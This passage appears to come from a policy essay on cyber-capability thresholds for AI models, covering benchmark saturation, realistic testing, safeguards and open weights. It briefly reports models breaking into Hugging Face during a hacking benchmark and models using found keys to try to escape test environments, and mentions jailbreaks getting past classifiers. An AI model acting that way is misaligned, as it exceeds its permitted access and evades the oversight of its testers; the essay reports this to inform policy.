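All of these thresholds except the compute figures need a test that can distinguish a dangerous model from a merely useful one. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that AI agents from Armadin, a company that sells automated security testing, surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025 the company considered these benchmarks "totally saturated", meaning that the best systems all score too high for the results to separate them. Armadin has a commercial interest in this claim, but Stanford's 2026 AI Index similarly warned that tests meant to be hard for years become saturated in months.

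Armadin's score depended on the further training and human expertise it added, as well as on the underlying model. A model could therefore fall below a threshold when the government tests it and exceed that threshold a month later, after a customer adapts it. According to the Commission's guidance, the software built around a weaker model may likewise create systemic risk.

Older benchmarks mostly consisted of staged puzzles and previously fixed flaws. Newer ones, such as the one the testing lab Irregular released in June, measure whether a model can run code on a remote machine, gain higher privileges and reach a restricted network. Slater would like tests that resemble real company systems and record how much effort an attack takes. In July he thought the field was still "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

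Realistic tests are risky. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a hacking benchmark at the time, and Forlini reports that Anthropic later confirmed three such break-ins by its own models. Slater has seen models use keys they found to try to escape their test environment. Testers can isolate a model more strictly, but that makes the test less like the real systems whose security it is supposed to predict.

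A threshold based on what a model can do must also specify whether the model is tested with its safeguards on. Fable 5 would do badly on a test of exploit writing with its classifiers on, and without them it is Mythos 5. Testing without safeguards seems right for a threshold that triggers security duties, since a jailbreak may get past them and a thief who copied the weights would not have to run them. For a rule about who may use the product, the version with safeguards matters more, and the tester should also measure how hard they are to bypass.

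In June, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that the government had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. If the reports are right, the public may soon lose access to findings from the only American agency that might contradict a classified score.

### What happens above the line

Supporters of thresholds can accept that a model's abilities are as dual-use as code. A threshold does not have to distinguish honest users from malicious ones if it only requires work from the developer, such as testing the model and protecting its weights, and the EU's version requires little of the maintainer. But a threshold that triggers a ban, as in the first part of China's draft, also restricts honest users.

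Fixed thresholds also become outdated, as the 56-bit limit did. Johnson (2026), in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reported in August that researchers were increasingly worried about cheaper, more efficient models. If the Commission raises the 10^25 threshold to keep pace with the most advanced models, the rules will stop covering older models that can hack as well as before. If it leaves the threshold alone, more and more ordinary models will cross it. Raising it makes sense if defenders have already fixed the flaws that the older models can find. Evidence from Project Glasswing suggests they mostly have not, since maintainers had fixed about one in eight reported flaws by November.

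Open-weight models make the timing problem worse. The three in *CyberDualEval* already complete most of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check, and the American programme does not test open-weight models before release. EU rules do cover them, but the Commission concedes that a provider may find it harder to carry out its duties once the weights are public, and so may need to deal with the risks before release. A threshold can therefore delay the spread of an ability, perhaps by months, but only while every capable developer is under a similar rule or chooses not to publish its weights.

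Suppose the maintainer wants to use a new model that has crossed all three thresholds. Under the EU rules, the developer has tested it and perhaps tightened its filters. Under the American order, banks and utilities on the trusted-partner list may get it before the maintainer does. If a Chinese company hosts it, a maintainer in another country can send it requests without an export taking place. Once the maintainer has access, an attacker may send the same request, and none of the thresholds determines which of them should get an answer. The provider still has to decide that with classifiers and identity checks, and a mistake can do more harm when the model is more capable.
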